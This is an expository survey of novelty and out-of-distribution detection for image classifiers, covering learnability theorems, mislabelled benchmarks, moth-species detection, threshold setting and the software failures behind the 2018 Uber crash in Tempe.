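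Luo and colleagues also ran a conventional detection test with one CLIP model, treating a standard dataset as known and their own benchmark pictures as new. With the model's confidence as the score, the AUROC on L1 was 83.0% when the known data were photographs of pets, 73.8% with the ten object classes of STL-10, and 39.5%, which is worse than chance, with CIFAR-100. The model's average confidence in the benchmark pictures was the same in all three comparisons, but its confidence in the supposedly known pictures changed and was evidently lowest for CIFAR-100's tiny photographs. A detector's AUROC can thus depend as much on the choice of known data as on the new classes.

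### Answering without a list

Multimodal language models, such as those behind current chat assistants, take a picture and a written question and reply in free text, so they need no list of names. If the user asks what animal is in the picture, the model can answer "zebra" even if nobody listed that name beforehand. The objection of Miller and colleagues no longer applies directly here, because the model can answer with any name it can write.

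In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on pictures from ten datasets without giving them a list of classes. The models did better than methods that use CLIP to look up a name in a large collection of texts, but worse than CLIP with the right list. Conti and colleagues traced many of the errors to models answering at the wrong level of detail, for example "dog" for a picture labelled "beagle", or choosing the wrong class among very similar ones. They found that suitable prompts and reasoning before the answer can reduce both kinds of error.

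An overly general answer, such as "animal" for a zebra, is a milder mistake than the ones in earlier sections because it is still true, whereas "horse" is false. But it doesn't help someone counting zebras, and it complicates scoring, since a program that checks for the exact word "beagle" will mark "dog" as wrong. Later papers aim to make the answers more precise, including *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026), as its title indicates. Greater precision adds a risk of error, because a model that answers "zebra" is right about every species of zebra, while one that also names the species can be wrong.

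Kisel and colleagues examined how much the results depend on scoring. They asked the models for a free answer, then used a text network to find the ImageNet class name closest to that answer. For comparison, they also gave the models all thousand names and asked them to choose one. The table shows accuracy in percent on the corrected labels.

| Model | Free answer, matched to the closest name | Choice from the list, exact name required | Choice from the list, matched to the closest name |
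|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.6 | 52.8 | 62.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 68.2 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.7 | 71.4 | 74.4 |
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

Two of the four models did better without the list of a thousand names than with it, partly because models given the list sometimes returned a name that wasn't on it, which the exact comparison counts as wrong. None of the four reached SigLIP 2's 87.1%. The best of them, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so these figures are better evidence about the testing method than about what current models can do.

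The scoring also makes the task closed-set again, because it converts every free answer to one of the thousand ImageNet names, however far the answer is from all of them. This happens even when a picture shows something outside these classes. About 4% of the relabelled pictures do, and Kisel and colleagues count any answer to them as correct because there is no right name to compare it with. Declining to answer would therefore score no higher than guessing. That is reasonable in a test of naming familiar classes, but the accuracies in the table don't measure whether a model indicates that it doesn't recognise an object.

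When a model should decline to name an object depends on whether it must choose from a fixed list of classes. A classifier restricted to "horse", "dog" and "cat" should reject every zebra, but a model that answers in free text should name the zebra and decline only if it cannot identify it. Answering in free text does not guarantee this behaviour, because the model can still give the name of the most similar familiar class, as a closed-set classifier does. It could also describe the object without naming it, which a closed-set classifier cannot do, but a test that compares names would mark that answer wrong.

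Users can also give such a model a few example pictures with their question, much as they would give an older system labelled training data. In *Large Multimodal Models as General In Context Classifiers*, Garosi (2026) found that the models struggle with open-world classification when the examples come with imperfect information. Garosi proposed CIRCLE, a method in which the model labels the examples itself and revises each label based on the others. With CIRCLE, the models outperformed CLIP-type classifiers.

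A model that could name every class would still encounter new individuals. Hong, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization*, consider an assistant that remembers a user's own belongings and pets over many conversations. A yellow puppy is not a new class, but the assistant has to judge whether the puppy in today's picture is the one in its memory. Mistaking a new puppy for the old one mixes up facts about the two, while the opposite error splits one animal's history in two, so the assistant can no longer use all of it.

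Their system retrieves the most similar remembered individuals, giving more weight to recent memories because appearances change, and then prompts the language model to decide whether the puppy is one of these or new. It also regularly compares the stored individuals with one another to find entries to merge. The list of known individuals differs for every user and grows with use, so web data cannot supply it in advance.

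## Whether novelty can be learned from known classes alone

Whether a picture shows a new class depends on the labels. A classifier that tells bird species apart should reject a picture of a sparrow species missing from its training data, while one that tells birds from mammals should label the same picture "bird". A pencil sketch of a house sparrow doesn't show a new class if house sparrows are one of the classifier's known classes.

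People who disagree about how to detect new classes often disagree first about what counts as new, and also about what anyone can guarantee without examples of them.

### The same picture under different labels

Suppose an engineer has pictures of horses and dogs, all with brown or black coats. If she labels them by animal, a white horse belongs to a known class and a brown cat to a new one. If she labels the same pictures by coat colour, the white horse is new and the brown cat is known. A density model trained only on the pictures gives the two test pictures the same scores in both cases, so whichever picture it scores as more novel, the ranking is wrong for one of the two sets of labels.

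*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves a general result of this kind, the Label Blindness Theorem. It shows that methods that learn without labels, for example by predicting hidden parts of a picture, fail if the information they need for that task is independent of the information that determines the labels. Full independence is an extreme case, since a model that can fill in the missing half of a horse has learned something about horses. But the paper also introduces a test in which known and new classes come from the same dataset and overlap heavily. It reports that existing methods without labels fail under the theorem's conditions, and that zero-shot detectors fail in a similar way.

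How finely the classes are divided also matters. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed makes up 1/2,000 of the data and each cat breed 1/20. A model that learns the frequency of each breed therefore treats any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals. They conclude that the user defines what is out-of-distribution, and that even a user who knows what she wants can find it hard to write that definition down.

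Researchers also disagree about whether the sketch of the sparrow is out-of-distribution. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some count a change of style as out-of-distribution. The definition matters for training. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes in altered or unfamiliar pictures. An engineer who wants the classifier to classify sketches could lose more from outlier exposure than she gains.

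### Two new classes that need opposite scores

Now suppose the labels are settled, and the program takes a single measurement $x$ from each picture. Known inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 with a variance of 1, and the novelty score is $x$ itself. If inputs from a new class follow the same bell curve centred on $\mu$, the difference between a new input and a known one has a mean of $\mu$ and a variance of 2, so

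$$\text{AUROC} = P(x_{\text{new}} > x_{\text{known}}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. A new class centred on +1 gives an AUROC of 76%, and one centred on −1 gives 24%. Reversing the score swaps the two results. The training data cannot tell the engineer which class will appear, because they are the same in both cases. Another million known pictures would locate the centre of the known curve more precisely, but they would contain no information about which side the new class is on.

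She could use the distance from 0 as the score, which works on both sides. But this score fails for a new class with the same centre as the known inputs and a smaller spread, much as density models failed on house numbers. The table gives the AUROC in percent for each combination.

| Novelty score | New class centred on +1 | New class centred on −1 | New class centred on 0, half the standard deviation |
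|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 76 | 24 | 50 |
| $-x$ | 24 | 76 | 50 |
| Distance from 0 | 64 | 64 | 30 |

A more accurate model of the known classes doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues give a similar example with a new class centred on +2. A density model with the correct centre, 0, scores each input by its distance from 0 and reaches an AUROC of 86%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the known inputs very badly but raises the AUROC to 92%, because the score then increases with $x$. If the new class were centred on −2, the same change would lower the AUROC to 8%.

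*GradPCA* (2025) states a theorem that, for any detector and any distribution of known inputs, there is a distribution of new inputs on which the detector does no better than random guessing. One example is a new class whose inputs all fall in a region where the detector accepts every input as known.

### Conditions for a guarantee

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) establishes when a guarantee is possible. It treats detection as a problem in PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how much data a learning algorithm needs.

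In their set-up, a *domain* consists of a distribution of known inputs and a distribution of new ones, mixed in some proportion. The engineer doesn't know the domain, but she assumes that it belongs to a certain set. Her algorithm sees only examples of known classes and picks a classifier from a fixed collection, such as all networks of one design. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm gets as close as she likes to the lowest error in the collection, given enough data, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set. If $\alpha$ is the share of new inputs, the error to minimise is

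$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the average loss of classifier $h$ on known inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its average loss on new ones.

The first obstacle is overlap between known and new inputs. Suppose every picture is a silhouette at dusk, in which horses (known) and zebras (new) look identical. If 10% of the animals are zebras, the best classifier accepts everything and has an error of 0.1. If 90% are zebras, the best one rejects everything and also has an error of 0.1. But the training data contain only horses, so the algorithm has to return the same classifier in both cases. Any classifier's two errors add up to 1, so they can't both be close to 0.1. Fang and colleagues prove that if the collection of available classifiers includes some with almost no error on known inputs and others with almost none on new inputs,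 any overlap makes detection unlearnable, so no algorithm works for all domains.

Ruling out overlap is not enough. Detection remains unlearnable over the set of all domains without overlap if three conditions hold:

- for every input, some classifier in the collection rejects it;
- there is no limit to how many different inputs a classifier may accept;
- the collection has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest number of inputs that its classifiers can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

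A finite VC dimension makes learning possible in ordinary classification. It doesn't help a model learn to detect new classes from known classes alone, because inputs from new classes can lie in the gaps between the training examples.

The positive results each add an assumption about the inputs:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** With one known class and no overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the collection contains practically every way of accepting and rejecting inputs. The algorithm can then memorise the known inputs.
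- **Finitely many possible known distributions.** Detection is learnable if and only if, for each of them, a single classifier is close to the best on known inputs and also on every new distribution that might accompany them.
- **New inputs everywhere else.** Detection is learnable if known and new inputs together cover the whole space with a density between fixed limits, and a collection of limited complexity contains a perfect classifier. New inputs must then appear wherever known ones do not.
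- **A gap.** If new inputs are always more than a certain distance from known ones, detection is learnable under suitable conditions, and a detector based on nearest neighbours succeeds.

Digital pictures satisfy the condition of finitely many inputs only in a formal sense. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different pictures, so nobody can collect every horse photograph that might appear. A gap between known and new classes is more realistic when house numbers appear among animals than when zebras appear among horses. Fang and colleagues say that the theory of new classes close to known ones is an open problem.

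They also prove that thresholds on the softmax value or the energy score can be sufficient when the number of possible inputs is finite and nothing overlaps. This gives only limited support for those scores, because in the theorem the algorithm may choose any weights for the network, including weights that ordinary training on horses and dogs would never produce.

### Theorems before and after 2022

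Fang, Lu and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (2021). They generate artificial inputs from a broad distribution and estimate how common known inputs are around each one. Where known inputs are rare, the artificial input becomes a training example for an extra "unknown" output. If the artificial inputs cover every place where new inputs can appear, and some classifier in the collection separates known from unknown perfectly, the best classifier for the artificial inputs is also the best for the real ones. The error above this optimum then shrinks at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples, the usual rate for closed-set classification, so a hundred times as much data reduces it to about a tenth. The 2022 paper, which shares several authors with this one, calls these assumptions "very strong and unpractical".

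In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to AUROC. The bell-curve example fails their necessary condition for learnability, so detection of the new classes at +1 and −1 cannot be learned, however much known data there is. The best possible AUROC is 76% for each class, so a detector that learned to reach it on both would also reach 76% on an equal mixture of the two. But no score can exceed 64% on the mixture, which is what the distance from 0 achieves.

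Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the domain. This turns several negative results into positive ones.

| Assumption | Learnable if the data needed may vary by domain? | Learnable with one limit for all domains? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and new inputs don't overlap | No | No |
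| They are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if known inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They don't overlap, and the known region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and known inputs also have a continuous distribution | Yes | No, even if the region is of limited size |

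A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result marked "No" in the first row disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper.

Their basic algorithm accepts an input only if it could not be new in any domain that fits both the assumption and the training data. For example, if new inputs are always more than 2 units from known ones, the algorithm accepts everything within 2 units of a training example. It never accepts a new input, and it rejects fewer known ones as the training data grow. However, the engineer has to know this distance in advance, and she cannot learn from pictures of horses how far away the nearest zebra will be.

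### What the theorems leave open

These worst-case results show that no algorithm can guarantee good results for every new class in a broad set, but they don't show that detectors fail on the classes that actually appear. New animals, for example, aren't chosen to defeat a detector. If nine out of ten new classes in the example had been centred on +1, the score $x$ would have an average AUROC of 71%, and an engineer would be right to use it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, or because typical cases are easier than the worst ones.

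However, her reason for using $x$ would come from experience with earlier new classes, not from the known data. Existing detectors also depend on assumptions about new classes, even if nobody states them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives detection rules from assumed distributions of known and new inputs. In this framework, different assumptions about the new inputs lead to different ways of adjusting a network's features, which can explain several existing techniques.

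The theorems also don't apply when a designer has more than examples of known classes. A description of a zebra, a sample of stand-ins for new classes, or a network trained on web pictures of zebras can each narrow the set of possible domains. Experiments are needed to determine whether they narrow it correctly.

### Detectors that answer a different question

Li and colleagues make a more practical objection, arguing that better scores can't fix the usual detectors because these detectors test for the wrong thing. Confidence-based detectors test whether the classifier is uncertain about which known class to choose, while distance-based detectors test whether the input's features are far from those in training. An input from a new class can have features close to those in training and still be confidently assigned to a known class, so both kinds of detector can miss it.

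Their tests found that networks often gave low confidence scores to pictures of known classes that contained several objects, and high scores to pictures of new classes. Distances did no better in a small example. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, since nothing in training had required the network to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

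Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on the features of four ImageNet networks to find out how much of the error is avoidable. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from examples of both known and new classes, whereas a real detector has no examples of the new ones. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder new classes from the known ones. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

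A second kind of error comes from features that are irrelevant to the new class. Using examples of the new class to select the most useful directions among the features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But with one of the networks, the directions that helped most with new ImageNet classes made detection worse for textures and plants. In a real network, as in the example of the two bell curves, the best score depends on which new class appears.

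They also tested several proposed remedies:

- **An "other" output.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
- **Disagreement between models.** One can train several networks, or estimate a range of plausible weights, and treat disagreement as a sign of novelty. But more training data make the models agree. In a test with three known classes, detection got worse as the known data grew, until it was about as good as with a single model.
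- **Larger models and more data.** The largest model they tested was a version of DINOv2, which learned from web pictures without labels. With the maximum logit as the score, it accepted 45% of the pictures in ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes, at the 95% setting. A standard ResNet-50 accepted 80%. The oracle's error on the DINOv2 features was still above 5%.

The experiments support the claim that known classes alone don't determine the right score, but they give less support for the word "wrong". Using the DINOv2 model with the same simple score nearly halved the share of new pictures accepted as known. Li and colleagues recognise that training on varied data helps. In their comparison of 54 models, detection rose almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75% accuracy, above which it depended more on the models' training data. Some of the best detectors had trained on a larger version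 of ImageNet that includes the supposedly new classes.

How to interpret one of their tests also depends on what counts as new. At the 95% setting, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentences about photographs. This is no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data (the second sentence follows, contradicts the first or does neither), so a classifier meant to reject only new classes should accept these examples.

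### Known classes among the "new" pictures

Even when everyone agrees on the definition, the test pictures may not fit it. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) count a picture as new for an ImageNet classifier only if it contains no object from the thousand classes, not even in the background. They looked through 400 random pictures from each of the common test sets, ignoring unclear cases. The table shows a selection.

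| Test set | Pictures containing a known class (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6 |
| The 360 dropped ImageNet classes used to test OpenMax | 26.9 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Sometimes the "new" class is a known one under another name. Places has a class "hayfield", while ImageNet has "hay". In other cases a known object appears in the picture, such as a plate next to a table knife. Pictures in the "striped" class of Textures often show zebras, and zebra is an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues used the "striped" class as an example of networks' overconfidence about new inputs, so some of that confidence may have been justified.

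These errors penalise good detectors. One picture of a flying fox (a large bat) had oranges, a known class, in the background. A strong network confidently recognised the oranges, and the evaluation counted this as a mistake. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the picture. On Species, a detector that rejected every truly new picture and accepted 95% of the others would still appear to accept 54% of the inputs labelled as new.

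Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the affected pictures and tested a vision transformer again. The share of new pictures accepted at the 95% setting fell for every set, in some cases by more than half. On Species, it fell by 25.6% for the maximum softmax value and 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance (apparently in percentage points). The corrections therefore also widened the difference between the two detectors.

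The correction matters because much of the evidence that a strong classifier is enough comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark. A perfect detector would rank all truly new pictures in the easy set above the known ones and treat the other 53.4%, which contain known objects, like ordinary known pictures. Its AUROC would be 0.466 × 100% + 0.534 × 50%, or about 73%. The maximum logit reached 78.7% in tests by Vaze and colleagues, so part of its score must have come from rating pictures with known objects as more novel than ordinary known pictures. A more accurate network would recognise more of these objects and score lower, which might help to explain why Wang and colleagues found that detection worsened as accuracy rose on large datasets.

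As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 pictures from 64 new classes, and checked every picture themselves. They had to make many decisions about what the known classes cover. ImageNet's orangutan class, for instance, lists both the general word and the scientific name of the Bornean species. They didn't count the Sumatran orangutan as new, because it fits the general word even though it doesn't fit the scientific name. They did count the northern elephant seal as new, because it has no external ears, unlike sea lions, which are a known class.

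On NINCO, many of the eleven detection methods tested had difficulty consistently beating the maximum softmax value. Training on larger datasets generally helped, especially for methods that use features, but results also depended heavily on the kind of training. Many detectors, including some that did well on photographs, failed on simple artificial images like those a faulty camera might produce. Cleaner tests remove one source of error, but they do not provide a detector that works for everything.

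### What each view has to assume

The view that a classifier must model the boundaries of its known classes assumes that inputs from new classes fall outside those boundaries in the chosen features. Training with stand-ins for new classes also assumes that the stand-ins represent the classes that appear later. To test these assumptions, one group could fix the detector and its threshold before a second group chooses the new classes, ranging from close relatives of the known classes to unrelated objects. The groups could then repeat the test with more data from the known classes. Errors should shrink if there is a gap between the known and new classes, but level off if the classes overlap.

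A strong ordinary classifier is enough to detect new classes only if they lack some of the features it uses to recognise known ones. Comparing published models is a poor test of this because they were trained on different data. A better test would be to train networks of different accuracy on the same pictures, then measure how well each detects new classes, using hand-checked pictures of classes that none of them had trained on. These classes should include some that share nearly all the familiar features, such as donkeys for a classifier trained to recognise horses.

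Descriptions help if the engineer has described every class that will appear and each picture fits the description of its own class better than that of a known class. The standard tests guarantee the first condition. Adding undescribed classes to these tests, such as chairs and other animals in a test of zebras and okapis, would show how often the system labels an undescribed object as a described class.

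A model trained broadly on images and text can recognise a class only if the class was common enough in the training data and either a person or the model can supply a suitable name for it. Products and newly described species that first appeared after a model's training data were collected would make a good test. Researchers could compare them with older classes that look equally distinctive. Including the correct name in the list of candidate names would measure how well the model recognises classes absent from its training, and leaving it out would measure whether the model rejects inputs it cannot name.

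## Whether novelty detection works in deployed classifiers

Suppose a camera takes 10,000 pictures, and 100 of them show objects from new classes. A detector catches half of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It raises 545 alarms, of which 50 (9%) are correct.

If half of the 10,000 pictures instead show new classes, the same detector with the same threshold raises 2,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 91% of its alarms are correct. A detector's usefulness therefore depends on how common new classes are where it is used, and a good benchmark result doesn't guarantee that it will be useful in a particular setting.

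### Setting the threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs $C_f$, such as a minute of someone's time, and a missed new input costs $C_m$. If an input has probability $p$ of being new, flagging it costs $(1-p)\,C_f$ on average and accepting it costs $p\,C_m$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If missing a new class is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag every input with more than a 9% chance of being new, even though most of its alarms may then be false.

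The share of new inputs enters through Bayes' rule. With $\pi$ as the share of inputs from known classes, the same condition becomes

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{known})} > \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{C_f}{C_m}$$

When 99% of inputs are from known classes and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag a picture only if it is at least 9.9 times as typical of new classes as of known ones. If half the inputs are new and the errors are weighted the same way, this threshold falls to 0.1, so much weaker evidence is enough.

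Engineers rarely have these densities, but they can try several thresholds and add up the losses from errors at each one. The table shows these totals for the first camera, assuming that the scores of known and new pictures form two bell curves of equal width and that a false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

| Known pictures flagged | New pictures caught | False alarms | Correct alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
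|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 10 | 7 | 936 | 9,268 |
| 1% | 25% | 99 | 25 | 851 | 7,621 |
| 5% | 50% | 495 | 50 | 995 | 5,495 |
| 20% | 79% | 1,980 | 79 | 2,191 | 4,089 |

If each miss carries a penalty of 10, the best of these thresholds flags 1% of known pictures. Without a detector, the camera would miss all 100 new pictures, for a total penalty of 1,000. The common choice of flagging 5% of known pictures barely reduces that total. If the penalty per miss is 100, the best threshold in the table flags 20%. The AUROC is 88% in every row, so the engineer can't use it to choose between the thresholds.

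Someone deploying a novelty detector needs to estimate the share of inputs that are new and the harm from each kind of error. She can estimate the share by checking a random sample of the system's inputs. If 1% are new, a sample of 500 contains five on average, which gives only a rough estimate, and the share may change with the season or the place. The harm is often harder to estimate. In medicine, for example, it depends on which condition is missed. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier of skin photographs on conditions absent from its training data, and used a table of penalties for different errors to approximate the effect on patients.

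Sometimes the choice of threshold depends on how many alarms the staff can check. If they can look at only 125 of the 10,000 pictures, the engineer has to choose a threshold near the one in the second row, whatever the costs are.

### New species of moth

Entomologists monitor moths with light traps and cameras, and a classifier can name the species in the pictures. Scientists have described only a minority of insect species, so the classifier will regularly receive pictures of species that could not have been in its training data. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 methods for detecting such pictures.

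The known classes were 2,497 moth species in northeastern North America, 2,603 in western Europe and 636 in Central America, with a separate classifier for each region. The new inputs were of three kinds. *Local* species occur in or near the region but were missing from the training data, and represent undiscovered species. *Non-local* species come from Australia and represent invasive species. The third kind is other insects and some arachnids, which moth traps also attract.

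The table shows the AUROC (%) for two scores from an ordinary classifier and for a classifier that was also trained with the energy method on other moth species as stand-ins for unknown species.

| Region | Method | Local moths | Australian moths | Not moths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Maximum softmax value | 86.7 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| North America | Maximum logit | 73.8 | 79.4 | 91.4 |
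| North America | Energy, with stand-ins | 87.4 | 95.1 | 92.5 |
| Western Europe | Maximum softmax value | 86.0 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| Western Europe | Maximum logit | 70.7 | 77.2 | 89.3 |
| Western Europe | Energy, with stand-ins | 84.6 | 94.8 | 89.5 |
| Central America | Maximum softmax value | 86.7 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| Central America | Maximum logit | 86.5 | 87.9 | 91.6 |
| Central America | Energy, with stand-ins | 90.0 | 93.8 | 91.2 |

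Local moths are the new species that biologists most want to find, but they were the hardest to detect in most of these comparisons, probably because many are close relatives of known species. Of the 617 local species in North America, 463 share a genus with a known species, compared with 553 of the 4,662 Australian species.

The maximum logit did much worse than the maximum softmax value on moths in North America and Europe, although Vaze and colleagues had found it slightly better on other data. Known-class accuracy does not explain the difference, since it was higher in those two regions (89.7% and 88.4%) than in Central America (85.4%), where the two scores did about equally well.

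Stand-ins helped most in Central America, which had the smallest training set. Their benefit also depended on which images were used. When Chen and colleagues replaced the stand-in moths with everyday objects from TinyImageNet, the AUROC for local Central American moths fell from 90.1% to 85.3%, slightly below that of the ordinary classifier.

A novelty detector's accuracy can change when its classifier is retrained. Chen and colleagues trained the North American classifier three times, and a detector based on nearest neighbours reached AUROCs of 76.6%, 39.5% and 76.9% on local moths. The second result is worse than chance, so an engineer who retrains a classifier should test its novelty detector again before using it. Detection methods also differ in speed. On the same machine, one method took about twenty minutes to process 4,000 pictures, while computing the maximum softmax value took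 under eight seconds. Slowness alone could rule out a method for a trap that collects pictures every night for years.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the detectors responded to the insects or to their surroundings. When they painted over only the moth in each picture, the AUROC of the maximum softmax value fell from 80.0% to 46.6%. When they masked the background instead, it fell only to 76.0%. The detector was evidently using the moths, which is reassuring because photographs from different places often differ in background.

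### Alarms at Barro Colorado Island

The most realistic part of Open-Insect is a set of 197 pictures that the team collected on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, showing 133 species that the Central American classifier had not trained on. Of these species, 59 are probably new to science, because their DNA differs from the closest match in a reference database by more than 1.5%, a common threshold for separating sibling species.

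Chen and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of known-species pictures, then measured how many of the island's pictures it flagged. They chose this measure because few taxonomists are available to check flagged pictures. Detectors with a higher AUROC on the benchmark's local moths also tended to flag more of the island's new species, which is good evidence that the benchmark ranks methods sensibly.

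The alarms may still be unreliable in use. The Central American test set contains 18,163 pictures of known species, so a threshold that flags 5% of them raises about 908 false alarms. Even if the detector also caught all 197 pictures from the island, only 18% of its alarms would be correct.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, tested newer methods on the same island pictures and reported average precision as well as AUROC. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right. To compute average precision, an evaluator lowers the threshold in steps until the detector catches every new input, and averages the precision along the way. A random score gets an average precision about equal to the share of new inputs, which would be 1.1% here if Tan and colleagues used all 18,163 known pictures.

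| Method | AUROC (%) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ASCOOD | 81.1 | 11.1 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.9 | 5.9 |
| CADRef | 93.1 | 10.2 |
| MixOE | 95.0 | 32.1 |
| CUBE | 96.1 | 38.8 |

CUBE has an AUROC of 96.1%, but on average well over half of its alarms are false. AUROC and average precision can also rank methods differently. Mahalanobis++ beats ASCOOD by almost ten points of AUROC but has only about half of ASCOOD's average precision. AUROC counts every pair of a known and a new picture equally. When new pictures are rare, precision depends mostly on the few known pictures with the highest novelty scores, and a detector can have a good AUROC while ranking hundreds of known moths above most of the new ones.

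CUBE is designed for new species that resemble one or two known ones. Most methods that train on stand-ins teach the network one general idea of "unknown". CUBE instead gives each known species $c$ its own rejection output, or exit, next to its ordinary logit. If $z_c$ is the ordinary logit and $e_c$ the exit's, the probability that a picture resembling species $c$ is actually something else is

$$\pi_c = \frac{e^{e_c}}{e^{z_c} + e^{e_c}}$$

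During training, each stand-in picture raises the exit logits of only the few known species it most resembles. If a species has an ordinary logit of 4 and an exit logit of 5, $\pi_c$ is 73%, which is strong evidence against that species even if no other species fits better.

This design improves detection slightly. On local Central American moths, the same network had an AUROC of 92.9% without pictures of other moths as stand-ins, 94.9% with a simple use of them and 95.8% with all of CUBE's components. Most of the improvement came from simply adding the stand-ins.

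Tan and colleagues also tested a version that uses where each picture was taken. It raised the AUROC on Australian moths from 98.7% to 99.7%, which is unsurprising, because a moth photographed in Australia is unlikely to belong to a Central American species. On the island pictures, it lowered the AUROC from 96.1% to 95.7% and the average precision from 38.8% to 36.0%. Location helps to detect new species when the test data takes them from another region, but it is less useful for undiscovered species, which live in the same place as the known ones.

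These tests used field data, but none was run on a deployed system. Chen and colleagues tested only high-resolution pictures because few labelled pictures from camera traps were available. Pictures from a working trap are often blurred or show only part of an insect, and a detector may reject them for reasons unrelated to novelty.

### Strangers and unsupported requests

In face recognition, inputs from new classes are often the majority. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one-to-many tests, in which a program searches a gallery of enrolled people for the person in a photograph. Some searches use photographs of people who are not in the gallery. NIST measures how often these searches return a false match, and how often the program misses an enrolled person at the same threshold.

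When most people who pass a camera are strangers, the serious mistake is to match a stranger to someone on the camera's list. Suppose 10,000 people pass and ten of them are on the list. If the program falsely matches one stranger in a thousand, it produces about ten false matches. Even if it recognises everyone on the list, about half of its matches are wrong. The calculation is the same as for rare zebras, except that the known class is now the rare one.

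Language assistants have a similar problem with requests that they don't support. For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected requests of 150 supported kinds from crowd workers, along with requests of other kinds. The classifiers they tested were good at naming the supported kinds but struggled to identify unsupported requests. An unsupported request can look very much like a supported one. For example, a customer who asks a banking assistant whether the bank is insured uses much the same words as one who asks for a balance. The classifiers predate today's large language models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

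### The crash in Tempe

The tests above measure how often a system flags new inputs, but not what happens next. An accident investigation can show this for a system in operation. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software had processed its observations of her.

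The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when it detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. It first classified her as a vehicle. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, it alternated between vehicle, unknown object and bicyclist for about five seconds.

Each label determined where the software expected her to go. It normally predicted an object's path from two things, the typical goal of objects of that kind and the object's earlier positions. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would usually continue along that lane. Two design choices made this work badly for her:

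- Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It had tracked her moving across the road, but each new label discarded that evidence.
- An object with the label "other", meaning unknown, had no goal. The software treated it as standing still, and did not consider it a possible obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path.

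"Other" was thus a kind of novelty flag, and the software responded to it by making the least cautious assumption available. A person walking towards the car's lane is a collision risk whether or not the software can classify her. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have predicted, without classifying her, that she would cross the lane.

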